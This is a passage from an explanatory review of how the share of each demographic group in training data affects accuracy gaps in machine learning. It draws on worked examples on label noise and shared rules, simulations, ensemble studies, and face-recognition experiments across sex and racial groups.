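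A maximin view, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off group, accepts any harm to other groups and moves the mix all the way to 89-11. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) describes this approach as increasing the harm to other groups only when necessary, and here every increase up to 89-11 is necessary. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) adds that no group's accuracy should be lower than it could be without harming the worst-off group. This condition rules out the kind of result Zietlow and colleagues found, but it allows a change of mix that harms other groups to help the worst-off one.

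*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests a stricter safeguard that combines equality with a baseline for each group, which rules out levelling down the better-off group. If the baseline is each group's error under a balanced mix, the safeguard forbids swapping samples between groups in the example, because every swap harms the easier group. The developer could only add samples from the harder group. The harder group's error could then approach 10 percent but would stay above the easier group's 9.4 percent.

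Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum standard that every group must meet. If the standard were an error of at most 11.2 percent, the harder group would have to supply about 69 percent of the samples, and the easier group's error would be 9.8 percent. A standard below 11 percent cannot be met with 10,000 samples, so the developer would have to look for better inputs or more data. If the target were equal errors instead, the developer would have the harder group supply 89 percent of the samples.

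### A shared rule with more noise in one group

In the examples so far, a group's samples helped only that group. The conclusion can reverse if the same rule holds for both.

Suppose a trial measures how much a drug lowers blood pressure. The average effect is the same in younger and older patients, but the measured change has a standard deviation of 20 points in older patients and 10 in younger ones. The researchers estimate the effect by averaging over all n patients. If a is the share of patients from group A, then a × n patients each contribute noise_A/n² to the variance of the estimate, and the others each contribute noise_B/n². This adds up to

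variance of the estimate = (a × noise_A + (1 − a) × noise_B) / n

where noise is the squared standard deviation, 400 for older patients and 100 for younger ones. With 100 patients, the variance is 4 if all of them are older, 2.5 if half are, and 1 if none are. A trial without older patients therefore gives the best estimate, and it is the best estimate for older patients too, because the effect is the same for them. Neyman's rule would have set the older patients' share at two thirds. It applies when the two groups may have different averages, so that measurements from younger patients are no help in estimating the average for older ones.

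With a shared rule, adding data can make an estimate worse. If researchers have 50 younger patients, the variance of their estimate is 2. If they add 50 older patients, whose measurements are noisier, and take the plain average, the variance rises to 2.5. Giving the noisier measurements less weight lowers it to 1.6, but 100 younger patients would still be better. In *Learning from Data of Variable Quality*, Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2005) studied the choice between several data sources with different amounts of noise and gave efficient algorithms for finding the best subset to learn from.

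*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) proves an upper limit of a similar form on the error of classifiers. The square of its main term is proportional to the average noise penalty of the data sources, weighted by their shares of the samples, divided by the total number of samples. If a fraction h of labels is randomly flipped, the penalty is ((1 − h)/(1 − 2h))², which is 1 for clean labels, 2.25 if a quarter are wrong and 9 if 40 percent are wrong. The paper concludes that a buyer should start with the source that has the lowest product of price and penalty. If all samples cost the same, that is the cleanest source. A source with a quarter of its labels wrong should come before a clean one only if its samples cost less than 44 percent as much.

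Petersen and colleagues likewise argue that, in medical imaging, giving the less noisy group a larger share of the training data can lower variance without adding bias, which helps both groups. They proposed this as a possible explanation for a result with brain scans, where a larger share of women slightly improved accuracy for both sexes. They did not test the explanation separately.

Most tasks probably combine a shared rule with something specific to each group. The previous section described a linear model of blood pressure in which k measurements have the same effects in women and men but each sex has its own baseline. Suppose women and men are equally common and the noise variance is four times as large for women. Apart from irreducible error, the expected squared error for women is then about

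noise_women/n_women + k × (average noise in the training set)/n

The first term favors more women and the second favors more men. The best mix depends on how much of the rule is shared:

| Shared effects (k) | Women's share for lowest average error | Women's share for lowest worst-group error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | close to 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 5 | 35% | 52% |
| 10 | 25% | 37% |
| 50 | 12% | 16% |

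With two shared effects, the balanced mix gives the lowest average error, whatever the ratio of the noise variances. With more than two, the harder group should supply less than half of the data. With ten, it should supply less than half even if the developer cares only about the worst-group error.

The calculation assumes that the measurements vary in the same way in both groups. If they do not, part of the rule may be learnable only from the noisier group. Suppose a drug works less well in people with weak kidneys, and nearly all the younger patients have healthy ones. The effect of weak kidneys may be the same at every age, but the researchers need older patients to measure it. Similarly, an image classifier may need X-rays from older patients to learn what disease looks like in an enlarged heart, even if those X-rays are poorly labeled.

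The amount of noise alone does not determine the mix. If a quarter of one group's labels are wrong and each group needs its own classifier, the errors are equal at an 80-20 split. But if the same classifier is best for both groups and their images are alike, the noisy group should supply nothing. Nobody can simply count how many of a large image model's millions of parameters the groups share, but in simulations researchers can set both the noise and the rule and see which effect is stronger.

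### Different rules in a model that is too simple

A model may also have to serve two groups that need different rules. In the driving example from the background section, the app used one pace for city and country trips, and that pace shifted gradually as the mix of trips changed. A classifier can change much more abruptly as the mix of groups changes.

Suppose a blood value indicates a disease if it is above 10 in women or above 14 in men. Values are spread evenly from 0 to 40 in both sexes, so 10 percent of each sex lies between 10 and 14. The model is not given the patient's sex and can learn only one cutoff. A cutoff of 10 is right for every woman and wrong for 10 percent of men, and a cutoff of 14 does the reverse. A cutoff of 12 is wrong for 5 percent of each.

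If training minimizes the number of wrong answers, the cutoff is 10 when women are the majority of the training data and 14 when men are. Moving from 49 to 51 percent women shifts all of the errors from women to men, but average error stays at 5 percent if the sexes are equally common among patients. A cutoff of 12 would give the lowest worst-group error, but no mix reliably produces it, because even at exactly 50-50 every cutoff from 10 to 14 gives the same total error. Most real classifiers train on a smoother measure of error, so their cutoffs usually move more gradually.

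In the blood-value example, the developer could give the model the patient's sex. Petersen and colleagues recommend additional inputs or separate predictions for each group when the right answer for the same image differs between groups. They recommend a more flexible model when the existing one cannot represent both rules. However, Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that training separate models raised the error in every group, because each model had fewer samples to learn from.

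A flexible model does not always find the right combination of rules. Larrazabal and colleagues trained very flexible networks on chest X-rays, and such networks can recognize a patient's sex from the image. The networks could probably have learned a rule that suited both sexes, but results for the sex in the minority were still clearly worse than when that sex supplied all the training images. Petersen and colleagues suggest that training prioritizes the majority and may settle on a solution that is not the best for the minority.

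### Systematic label errors

More samples can offset random label errors, which make the right rule harder to find, but not systematic errors that make a wrong rule fit the labels best. Suppose doctors miss a disease in a quarter of the women who have it and never diagnose it in healthy women. If 60 of every 100 women with a certain kind of X-ray have the disease, only 45 of the 100 will be labeled "diseased". A model that learns from these labels will answer "healthy", which is wrong for most of these women. If a quarter of all labels were instead wrong at random, 55 of the 100 women would be labeled "diseased", and the model could learn the right answer. With the missed diagnoses, the model gets the answer wrong for every kind of image where the true chance of disease is between 50 and 67 percent.

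More samples make the model less accurate on an image of diseased tissue if most similar images are labeled "healthy." Suppose the model predicts the most common label among similar images in its training set. With 11 such images, chance produces a majority of "diseased" labels, and therefore the right answer, 37 percent of the time. With 1,001 images, this happens less than once in a thousand times. The extra data reduce variance, which was the only thing that sometimes led to the right answer.

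Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested this kind of error on skin images, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. They split the patients into two groups by sex, age, race or skin color, which gave eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. In the training data for each combination, they changed a quarter of one group's "diseased" labels to "healthy". They then compared ten models trained on the altered labels with ten trained on the original labels, testing all of them against unaltered labels.

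The damage from altered labels depended on how easily a model could tell the two groups apart. In the five combinations where this was hardest, neither group had a statistically significant drop in accuracy. Jones and colleagues explain that the group with altered labels mostly recovered because the model used the same rule for both groups, and the other group's labels were correct. One of these datasets was the smallest in the study, so the tests may have missed some real losses. Where the groups were easier to tell apart, as in chest X-rays, the group with altered labels lost more accuracy and the other group was mostly unharmed. In one X-ray dataset, the model also did significantly worse on men after the researchers altered only women's labels. Jones and colleagues suspect that the model had learned separate rules for the two sexes and so had fewer useful samples for men.

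If the model uses one rule for both groups, increasing the mislabelled group's share of the training data makes predictions worse for both. Suppose the disease is equally common in women and men, and doctors miss it in a quarter of the women who have it and in none of the men. The share of sick patients with the wrong label is 5 percent if women make up 20 percent of the training set, and 20 percent if they make up 80 percent. At the higher share, the model predicts "healthy" for both sexes unless the true chance of disease is above 62.5 percent, compared with 52.6 percent at the lower share. A training set with fewer women would therefore serve women better. If the model has learned a separate rule for women, including fewer women would make that rule less reliable without correcting the error caused by the labels, and only better labels would help.

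Test data often contain the same errors. Petersen and colleagues cite a commercial system that was meant to predict patients' health care needs but used past costs as a substitute for need. Some patients had cost less because they had less access to care, and the system's predictions were severely biased by race. A test against recorded costs would have counted such predictions as correct. The same thing happens in the X-ray example if doctors also missed the disease in a quarter of the sick women in the test set. As women's share of the training data grows, the model's predictions match their test labels more often, and the measured accuracy gap may narrow while the model misses more women who are ill.

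## Simulations in which the experimenter sets each group's difficulty

Developers working with real X-rays can see that a model does worse on one group, but they often can't tell why. In a simulation, researchers set the difficulty themselves, so they know its source and can make it as large as they like. Claucich and colleagues did this in two ways and looked for the ideal mix of groups in the training data at each level of difficulty.

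### The two simulations

The researchers generated artificial women and men, some healthy and some diseased. Each person was a point on a plane, and the points formed Gaussian clouds for each combination of group and label. All the clouds had the same standard deviation, 0.2, and their centers lay symmetrically around the origin, so neither group had an advantage at the start. The researchers then trained basic, fully connected neural networks to separate healthy people from diseased ones.

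In the label-noise simulation, Claucich and colleagues mislabeled a randomly chosen share of the women, from 0 to 50 percent in steps of 5. In the rotation simulation, they kept all labels correct but rotated the line that best separates healthy from diseased women. They set it at 0 to 45 degrees from the men's line, which stayed horizontal, again in steps of 5. The choice of women as the harder group was arbitrary, and swapping the groups would give the same results.

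For each level of difficulty, they varied the training mix from all men to all women in steps of 10 percentage points, always with equal numbers of healthy and diseased people. For each combination of mix and difficulty, they trained 20 networks that differed only in their random starting values, and repeated this on five divisions of the data, for a total of 100 networks.

### The ideal mix under label noise

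Claucich and colleagues found that the ideal mix was 50-50 with clean labels and shifted toward women as more of the women's labels were wrong. The most uneven ideal mix they reported was 80-20. When a quarter of the women's labels were wrong, the accuracy gap was 1.3 points smaller with the balanced mix than with 80 percent women. When 40 percent were wrong, the gap was 10.6 points smaller with 80 percent women.

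A developer who switched to 80 percent women after finding any label noise would therefore have made the gap slightly larger. Women did better than men at 80 percent women and worse at 50 percent, so the gap must close between those two mixes. If the gap changes linearly, it closes at a little under 65 percent women when a quarter of women's labels are wrong, and at about 75 to 80 percent when 40 percent are wrong. The table compares these rough estimates with those from the learning-curve model in the previous sections, using p = 0.5.

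| Wrong labels among women | Women's share for lowest average error (model) | Women's share for zero gap (model) | Women's share for zero gap (simulation, estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 61% | 80% | under 65% |
| 40% | 75% | 96% | 75–80% |

The model predicts the right direction but greatly overstates how far the mix has to move to close the gap. Changing p would not fix this, because in the model equal errors always require 1/(1 − 2h)² times as many noisy samples as clean ones, where h is the share of wrong labels. That factor comes from worst-case results, and these networks may have been less affected by wrong labels. The men's data may also have helped the networks perform better on women.

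### Why one mix was best for both goals

In the simulation by Claucich and colleagues, the mix with the smallest gap also had the highest overall accuracy. In the learning-curve model, these are two different mixes, such as 80-20 and 61-39 when a quarter of the labels are wrong. The simulation's steps of 10 points could hide a small difference between the two mixes, but not one of 19 points.

In the model, minimizing the accuracy gap conflicts with maximizing average accuracy because the easier group's learning curve is still steep at 80-20. The two goals would not conflict if accuracy rose sharply once a group had enough samples and then hardly changed. Suppose there are 1,000 training samples, and a network can learn the men's rule from 200 clean samples and the women's from 700 noisy ones. Its accuracy on a group is 80 percent if it has learned that group's rule and 60 percent if it has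 not. Any mix with 70 to 80 percent women then gives 80 percent accuracy for both groups. A balanced mix gives 60 percent for women and 80 percent for men, and a mix with 90 percent women gives the reverse. The mixes with the smallest gap also have the highest average, because every other mix leaves one group's rule unlearned.

Claucich and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their design. The clouds had equal spread and symmetrical positions, so the best possible accuracy was the same for both groups, and a network that learned both rules well would have no accuracy gap. If the groups also differ in irreducible error, as groups of patients may, the two goals should conflict again.

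### Why noisy samples still helped

Claucich and colleagues do not say whether the women's test labels were also wrong, but their results show that these labels were clean, or at least much cleaner than the training labels. If 40 percent of the test labels were wrong, even a perfect classifier would agree with only 60 percent of them. Yet when 40 percent of the women's training labels were wrong and the training set was 80 percent women, single networks had an overall accuracy of 75.3 percent, and their accuracy was above that for women and below it for men.

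If the women's test labels had been as noisy as their training labels, a developer could have closed the measured gap only by lowering men's accuracy to 60 percent or less. Tilting the training data toward women would then have looked much less attractive, or a developer who cared only about the gap would have tilted it much too far.

When 40 percent of women's labels were wrong, their accuracy on clean test labels was more than 10 points below men's under a balanced mix. If women and men had come from the same clouds, a network could not have treated them differently, and their accuracy would have been equal under every mix. This therefore cannot have been a case where the same rule holds for both groups and their images are alike, in which noisy samples can do harm.

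The two groups must therefore have occupied at least partly different areas of the plane. A flexible network can fit its boundary to each area separately, so wrong labels in the women's area distort the boundary mainly there. Adding women's samples corrects the distortion, as long as most of their labels are right, but adding men's samples from elsewhere on the plane does little. The result therefore supports giving more data to a group with noisy labels if the model treats that group's images separately, but not to every group with noisy labels.

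At 50 percent noise, the women's labels are coin flips. Claucich and colleagues included this level but do not discuss it separately. If the model can learn the rule for women only from women's data, its accuracy for women will be about 50 percent under any mix. Average accuracy is then highest with no women in the training set, but the gap closes only with no men in it, because the model then has to guess for everyone. If the two groups share a rule, training on men alone gives both the highest average accuracy and the smallest gap. So even in this simulation, the case for giving the harder group more data must fail before the noise reaches 50 percent.

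### A training method that favors one group's rule

In the rotation simulation, the labels are correct and the women's boundary is as straight as the men's. Women are the harder group only because of the training method. Claucich and colleagues trained the network with L1 regularization, which is usually used to keep a model simple. It adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the network's weights.

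A linear classifier shows why this penalty disadvantages women. A horizontal boundary depends only on a point's vertical position, so the classifier can set the weight on the horizontal position to zero. If the weight vector has length 1, the absolute weights then add up to 1. A boundary at 45 degrees depends on both positions, with weights of about 0.71 each, which add up to 1.41, so the penalty is 41 percent higher for an equally accurate boundary. A network with several layers is more complicated, but the penalty probably pulls it toward the men's boundary too.

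The more women the training set contains, the more the network's training loss rises if it fails to fit their boundary. With 60 percent women, accuracy for women was higher and the gap between groups was smaller than with a balanced mix. The ideal share of women rose as the angle between the two groups' boundaries increased.

In practice, a developer might first try a weaker penalty or a different kind. Without the L1 penalty, the two groups would be equally difficult, and there would be no reason to give women more than half of the data. More generally, *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that difficulty depends on both the data and the model, so nobody can measure it from a dataset alone. The ideal mix for one model may therefore be wrong for another trained on the same patients and labels.

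### Ensembles

Claucich and colleagues also studied ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models trained on the same task. Ko, D'souza and colleagues had found in *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) that ensembles help most where a single model does worst. For each design, they trained 20 networks on the same small photographs of 100 kinds of objects. Compared with a single network, the ensemble was 14 to 29 percent more accurate on the ten worst kinds, depending on the design, and only 1 to 4 percent more accurate on the ten best. Average accuracy stopped improving after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst kinds continued to rise with up to 50.

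Claucich and colleagues found a similar pattern for women and men. With 40 percent wrong labels and a training set that was 80 percent women, an ensemble of 20 networks raised overall accuracy from 75.3 to 78.3 percent and cut the accuracy gap between the groups from 1.9 points to almost zero. Both groups gained, but men, who had the lower accuracy under this mix, gained more. In the label-noise simulation, ensembles raised accuracy for both groups and narrowed the gap at every noise level and under every mix.

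An ensemble reduces variance because networks with different starting values make different mistakes, some of which cancel out in the combined prediction. But all 20 networks learn from the same people, so they share any mistakes that come from an unrepresentative sample. An ensemble can make up for part of a group's disadvantage, but it can't supply information that the training set lacks. It can also change which mix closes the gap. In the example, 80 percent women was slightly too many for a single network but about right for 20, so a developer who plans to use an ensemble should compare mixes with the full ensemble.

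Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) found in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* that ensembles can widen gaps between groups. They trained 1,000 networks on face photographs and chest X-rays and compared ensembles of ten with single networks. The ensembles always performed better overall, but often helped one group more than the other. In one task, classifying people in photographs as under 40 or as 40 and over, the ensemble raised accuracy by 2.2 points but also widened the difference between women's and men's true positive rates by 1.7 points. (The true positive rate is the share of people in the target category whom the model puts there.) In some other tasks, the ensemble narrowed such differences.

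These results concern differences in particular kinds of error, not the accuracy gap, so they do not directly contradict those of Claucich and colleagues. Schweighofer and colleagues found that an ensemble helps a group more if its networks disagree more about that group. To test this, they had networks distinguish shirts from T-shirts. Each input showed the same picture twice for one group and two different pictures of the same type of garment for the other. Networks could use the two different pictures in different ways, so they disagreed more about the second group, and only that group benefited from the ensemble.

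In this test, the networks disagreed because one group's inputs contained more information, so the ensemble helped the group that already had an advantage. In the simulations by Claucich and colleagues, the disagreement probably came from wrong labels or too few samples, which would explain why the ensemble helped the group that was behind. Low accuracy under a balanced mix is not enough to tell which of these causes applies.

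Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, derived a condition under which an ensemble's majority vote cannot lower a group's recall, the share of its sick members whom the model detects, below the average of the individual networks. The condition is that, for these members, a large majority of networks is right more often than a large majority is wrong. If the networks make independent mistakes, a recall above 50 percent is enough. A majority of three such networks detects 65 percent of cases if each network detects 60 percent, but only 35 percent if each detects 40 percent. When the condition holds for both groups, neither is worse off, but the gap between them can still grow because one may gain more than the other.

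### A conclusion partly built into the definition

Claucich and colleagues define the harder group as the one with lower accuracy under a balanced mix, so giving that group more data will almost certainly narrow the gap. The easier group's accuracy minus the harder group's is positive at 50-50 by definition. It is usually negative when the harder group supplies all of the data, because the model has trained on no data from the easier group. The gap must therefore close at some mix between these two.

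A developer who uses this definition and minimizes the gap will therefore almost always give the harder group more than half of the data, whatever the source of its difficulty. In the previous section's example of irreducible error, the developer would give the harder group 89 percent of the data, although doing so helps that group very little.

More data from the harder group can fail to help it relative to the other group when both groups share a rule or when the extra data contain nothing new. *Identifying Key Challenges of Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) tested resampling on two standard image collections with equal numbers of images of each kind of object. The researchers estimated which kinds were harder, then oversampled those and undersampled the easier ones. Neither overall performance nor the gap between harder and easier kinds improved, even after they removed wrong labels from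 one of the collections. Oversampling generally reuses or adapts existing images, so it is a weaker test than collecting new ones, and kinds of objects are not demographic groups. But the study shows that low accuracy alone does not guarantee that a larger share of the data will help.

The definition does not determine how far the mix has to move or what happens to average accuracy. If the two groups are equally common and average accuracy rises while the gap narrows, the harder group must gain more than the easier group loses. That depends on the slopes of the learning curves. Because the definition does not guarantee it, the rise in average accuracy is better evidence against balanced training data than the smaller gap is, although the easier group may still have lost accuracy.

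The label-noise simulation is also less circular than a study of real data, because the researchers created the difficulty themselves. They knew before training any network that the women's labels were worse, and they could have found that training on fewer women gave better results. With photographs or X-rays, they could judge difficulty only from the results under a balanced mix. Claucich and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and would prefer to measure difficulty by how often experts get a case wrong, which would require several expert labels per image. They also warn that a balanced mix can be misleading if one group's samples vary less than the other's.

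### Groups that differ in spread

In *Bias-inducing geometries*, Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues (2022) studied groups with different amounts of variation, using a model simple enough to solve analytically. Each group is a Gaussian cloud with its own center and spread, and a linear rule assigns its labels without error. The two groups' rules can be identical, partly similar or unrelated. A single linear classifier must label both groups.

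Sarao Mannelli and colleagues calculated a classifier's accuracy for each group without having to train many classifiers. They used a method from statistical physics that applies when the number of people and the number of measurements per person are both very large. The method is not a rigorous proof, but its predictions matched their simulations. They compared the groups by dividing one group's accuracy by the other's.

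When the groups differed only in their rules and in how much data they supplied, equal amounts of data gave equal accuracy. If the rules were dissimilar, the classifier was more accurate for whichever group supplied more data. When the groups also differed in spread, equal amounts no longer gave equal accuracy. The classifier could be more accurate for a compact group even when that group supplied only 10 percent of the data, and the more varied group needed a larger share to reach the same accuracy.

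One likely reason is that a compact group's labels are more uniform. Suppose each cloud's center lies one unit from the boundary between the two labels. About 84 percent of the group lies on the same side, and so has the same label, if the standard deviation is 1, but only about 60 percent does if it is 4. A classifier can therefore do well on the compact group without learning its rule very precisely.

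Sarao Mannelli and colleagues relate this to drug trials, which often left women out because hormonal changes make their measurements more variable. Unlike in the blood-pressure example in the previous section, the drug's effect may differ between men and women, so a trial of men alone may lead to wrong doses for women. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues conclude that an unbiased classifier would need a higher share of women. This conclusion is about making accuracy equal for both groups, and a different share could give the highest average accuracy.

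Their model also shows why training a separate classifier for each group can leave a group worse off. When the groups' rules were similar enough and the dataset was not too small, a group with 10 percent of the data did better with joint training than with its own classifier. The larger group also benefited from joint training at intermediate dataset sizes, but not with a very large dataset, because it then had enough data to learn its own rule.

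Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?*, reached a conclusion that at first seems to be the opposite. They studied a neural network with one hidden layer, the layer of units between input and output. The inputs again come from Gaussian clouds, but all groups share one labeling rule, set by a single network of the same form. They proved upper limits on each group's loss and on the average loss.

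If the clouds have the same center, the limit on loss for the group with the smallest spread varies as 1/(1 + √share), so it falls as that group supplies more of the data. For the group with the largest spread, the limit varies as 1 + √share, so it rises with the group's share. These formulas leave out constants and describe limits, so they indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

Simulations with two groups agreed with the theory. When the minority had a tenth of the majority's variance, raising its share from 0 to 50 percent reduced both its own loss and the average. When it had ten times the majority's variance, raising its share from 0 to 30 percent increased both. The average rose partly because Li and colleagues weight each group's loss by its share of the training data, so a larger share for a group with high loss counts that loss more heavily. The weighting does not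 explain why the minority's own loss rose when it supplied more data.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that very large inputs push the network's units close to their highest or lowest output. A small change in the weights then barely changes the prediction, so these samples provide little information about the correct weights. The network also learns little from inputs with a very small spread, because they are nearly identical. Samples with a moderate spread are the most useful for both groups, since both follow the same rule.

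The two theories thus differ in a similar way to separate and shared rules under label noise. The more varied group may need more data to be served equally well if each group has its own rule, but if the groups share one, that group's samples may be less useful to everyone, including its own members. A developer who measures only the spread cannot tell which case applies.

Li and colleagues also tested their theory on 5,000 celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the label. Raising the share of men and raising the share of women had opposite effects on accuracy, as the theory predicted because the men's images were more spread out in the network's internal representation. But the spreads differed by only 4 percent (5.18 for men and 4.97 for women), so this is weak support. For the same task and collection of photographs, Claucich and colleagues found that the ideal mix was 80 percent men.

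## Experiments with face photographs

Researchers who work with real photographs can choose the training mix but can't control how hard the task is for each group. They usually draw training sets of equal size from one large collection, vary only each group's share, and test every model on the same images. This shows which mix works best for that collection, but not why the task is harder for one group, because lighting, pose, hairstyle and labeling mistakes may all differ between the groups.

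### Hair color

After their simulations, Claucich and colleagues trained models to recognize blond hair in CelebA photographs. They started with equal numbers of blond men, non-blond men, blond women and non-blond women, so sex did not predict hair color. They used ResNet-50, a common image network that had already learned general visual features from another large collection.

The task was harder for men, and the best training mix was 80 percent men. Compared with a balanced mix, this narrowed the accuracy gap by 3.4 points and raised overall accuracy by 0.45 percent. If both sexes count equally in the overall figure, men must have gained at least 2 points and women lost at least 1. As in the simulations, the rise in overall accuracy is more informative than the narrower gap.

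Claucich and colleagues did not test whether some feature of the photographs explains these results. CelebA contains few photographs of blond men, and many of them may show the same celebrities. If so, adding photographs of other blond men might help more than increasing the group's share with similar photographs.

### Women and men in face recognition

A face recognition system checks whether photographs show the same person. Developers train a network to sort photographs by person, then use its internal representations to compare photographs of people outside the training set. A group's share of the training set can therefore mean its share of the people or its share of the photographs.

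In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) also used CelebA, but women were the harder group in their task, so which group is harder depends on the task even within one collection. They trained six models on each of eleven mixes, from all women to all men. Every training set had 3,967 people and 70,000 photographs, with the same average number per person. For each test photograph, the model had to find another photograph of the same person in a balanced set.

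The accuracy gap closed when women made up about 90 percent of the training data, but almost entirely because results for men got worse. Compared with the balanced mix, women's accuracy changed by less than 1 point in every model, while men's fell by 2 to 6 points. In five of the six models, average accuracy was highest with 60 or 70 percent men, though by less than 1 point over the balanced mix. Although the task was harder for women, adding data for them improved their accuracy less than adding data for men improved men's.

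The number of photographs per person was the same for both sexes, so it cannot explain this result. Even untrained networks with random weights matched men more accurately than women. Part of the difficulty must therefore come from the photographs, the faces, or the design of the network rather than the training mix.

In a second experiment, Cherepanova and colleagues kept the numbers of women and men equal and varied the number of photographs per person. When women supplied 20 percent of the photographs, one model's accuracy for women was 75.3 percent if the photographs were spread thinly over many women, and 88.6 percent if they showed fewer women with the usual number of photographs each. Much of the difference came from a common training technique that shows the network each person equally often. A developer who changes the mix therefore has to decide whether to add more people or more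 photographs of each person.

The mix of groups in the test set also needs to be chosen carefully. If it matches the mix in the training set, a small group has few similar faces that the model could confuse. This makes the task easier for that group and can hide the harm from its small share of the training data.

Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, compared five mixes in steps of 25 points. Women were again the harder group. With the most accurate combination of dataset and training method, the gap was smallest at 75 percent women on all four test sets. (The abstract gives the opposite direction, but the results tables are clear.)

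Accuracy here is the share of same-person pairs that a system recognizes when it wrongly matches only one in 100,000 pairs of different people. On one set of African American faces, raising the share of women in the training data from 50 to 75 percent raised women's accuracy from 98.4 to 98.9 percent and lowered men's from 99.7 to 99.4. On a set of celebrity images from the web, the same change lowered women's accuracy from 27.2 to 24.2 percent and men's from 51.7 to 38.2. The gap between men and women narrowed on both sets, but on the second it narrowed only because men's accuracy fell more than women's.

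Pose and expression do not seem to be the main reason why women are harder to recognize. *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, K.S. and colleagues, 2020) found that the difference persisted when the photographs were limited to neutral expressions, to heads that were not tilted up or down, or to uncovered foreheads. Hairstyle may matter more. In *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?*, Wu and Bowyer (2023) selected pairs of photographs in which a similar area of the face was visible, and the difference between the sexes in how well same-person pairs matched shrank by 24 percent on average.

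### Mixes of four racial groups

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) made the largest comparison of mixes, testing 89 mixes of the four groups that the dataset BUPT-BalancedFace labels African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Every training set had 5,000 people with 18 photographs each. For 6,000 pairs of photographs from each group, the models had to decide whether both showed the same person. Gwilliam and colleagues measured bias by the variance of the four groups' accuracies, which is zero if all four are equal. The table shows five of the mixes. Where it names only one group, the other three share the rest of the training set equally.

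| Training mix | African (%) | Asian (%) | Caucasian (%) | Indian (%) | Average (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| 30% African | 73.0 | 71.8 | 79.3 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| 60% African | 76.0 | 72.1 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 9.5 |
| 60% Asian | 68.8 | 69.9 | 77.0 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 9.9 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |

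The last mix in the table had the smallest variance of all 89, but every group did worse with it than with the balanced mix. A developer who looked only at the variance would have chosen the last mix and levelled every group down.

Gwilliam and colleagues highlight the mix with 30 percent African faces, which cut the variance from the balanced mix's 13.5 to 8.2 without changing average accuracy. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Of the 22 mixes closest to balance, 21 had a lower variance than the balanced one, including one with extra Caucasian faces, the group that already did best. The average variance of the 22 was 11.4, so the balanced mix's variance was probably high by chance.

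The mix with 60 percent African faces is better evidence. It raised accuracy for African faces by 4.3 points, and no other group lost accuracy, even though each supplied only 667 people instead of 1,250.

African and Asian faces were equally hard under the balanced mix, but increasing each group's share of the training data had opposite effects. With 60 percent Asian faces, accuracy fell for all four groups, including by 1.8 points for Asian faces. In a separate test with only one group in the training set, a model trained on Caucasian faces was right on 76.4 percent of the Asian pairs, while one trained on Asian faces was right on only 71.8 percent. A developer could not have determined from the balanced results which of the two harder groups to favor.

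### Are the photographs to blame?

Asian faces may have helped so little because of how large they appeared in the pictures. The number of photographs per person was fixed, so it cannot explain the result. Gwilliam and colleagues found that Asian and Indian faces often filled much more of the picture in the training set than in the test set, while African and Caucasian faces were about the same size in both. Extra Asian photographs may therefore have been a poor match for the test set. Wu and Bowyer also found large uncontrolled variation in brightness, head pose and image quality in the dataset.

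A later study with the same dataset gave a different result for Asian faces. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) trained on all 28,000 people in BUPT-BalancedFace, then removed a random half of one group at a time without replacing the people removed. The averages in the last column are calculated from the four accuracies.

| People removed | African (%) | Asian (%) | Caucasian (%) | Indian (%) | Average (%) |
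|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4 | 94.2 | 96.7 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| Half of the African group | 91.9 | 93.8 | 96.1 | 94.3 | 94.0 |
| Half of the Asian group | 93.5 | 93.0 | 96.4 | 94.7 | 94.4 |
| Half of the Caucasian group | 93.5 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 94.6 | 94.4 |
| Half of the Indian group | 93.4 | 93.9 | 96.3 | 94.0 | 94.4 |

African faces were the hardest here, and removing half of them lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points, about twice the drop from removing half of any other group. The learning-curve argument predicts this if the harder group has the steepest curve, and the result suggests that a mix with more than a quarter African faces would raise average accuracy. The differences are small, though, and repeated training runs could change them.

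Removing half of the Asian group from the training data lowered accuracy on Asian faces by 1.3 points, while removing half of any other group lowered it by only about 0.4 points. Asian faces were thus the most useful for recognizing Asian faces, contrary to what Gwilliam and colleagues found. One possible reason is that this experiment used about 1.3 million photographs, compared with 90,000 in the earlier study.

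Neto and colleagues also showed that accuracy depends on which people the training set includes. They trained a classifier to recognize the dataset's four group labels and scored each person by how confidently it assigned that person's photographs to the labeled group. Accuracy for African faces was 92.8 percent when they kept only the highest-scoring half of the African group and 90.0 percent when they kept only the lowest-scoring half. This 2.8-point difference is larger than the 1.5 points lost by removing half of the group at random. Some low-scoring people probably had the wrong label, so the dataset may be less balanced than its head count suggests.

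### Adding one group at a time

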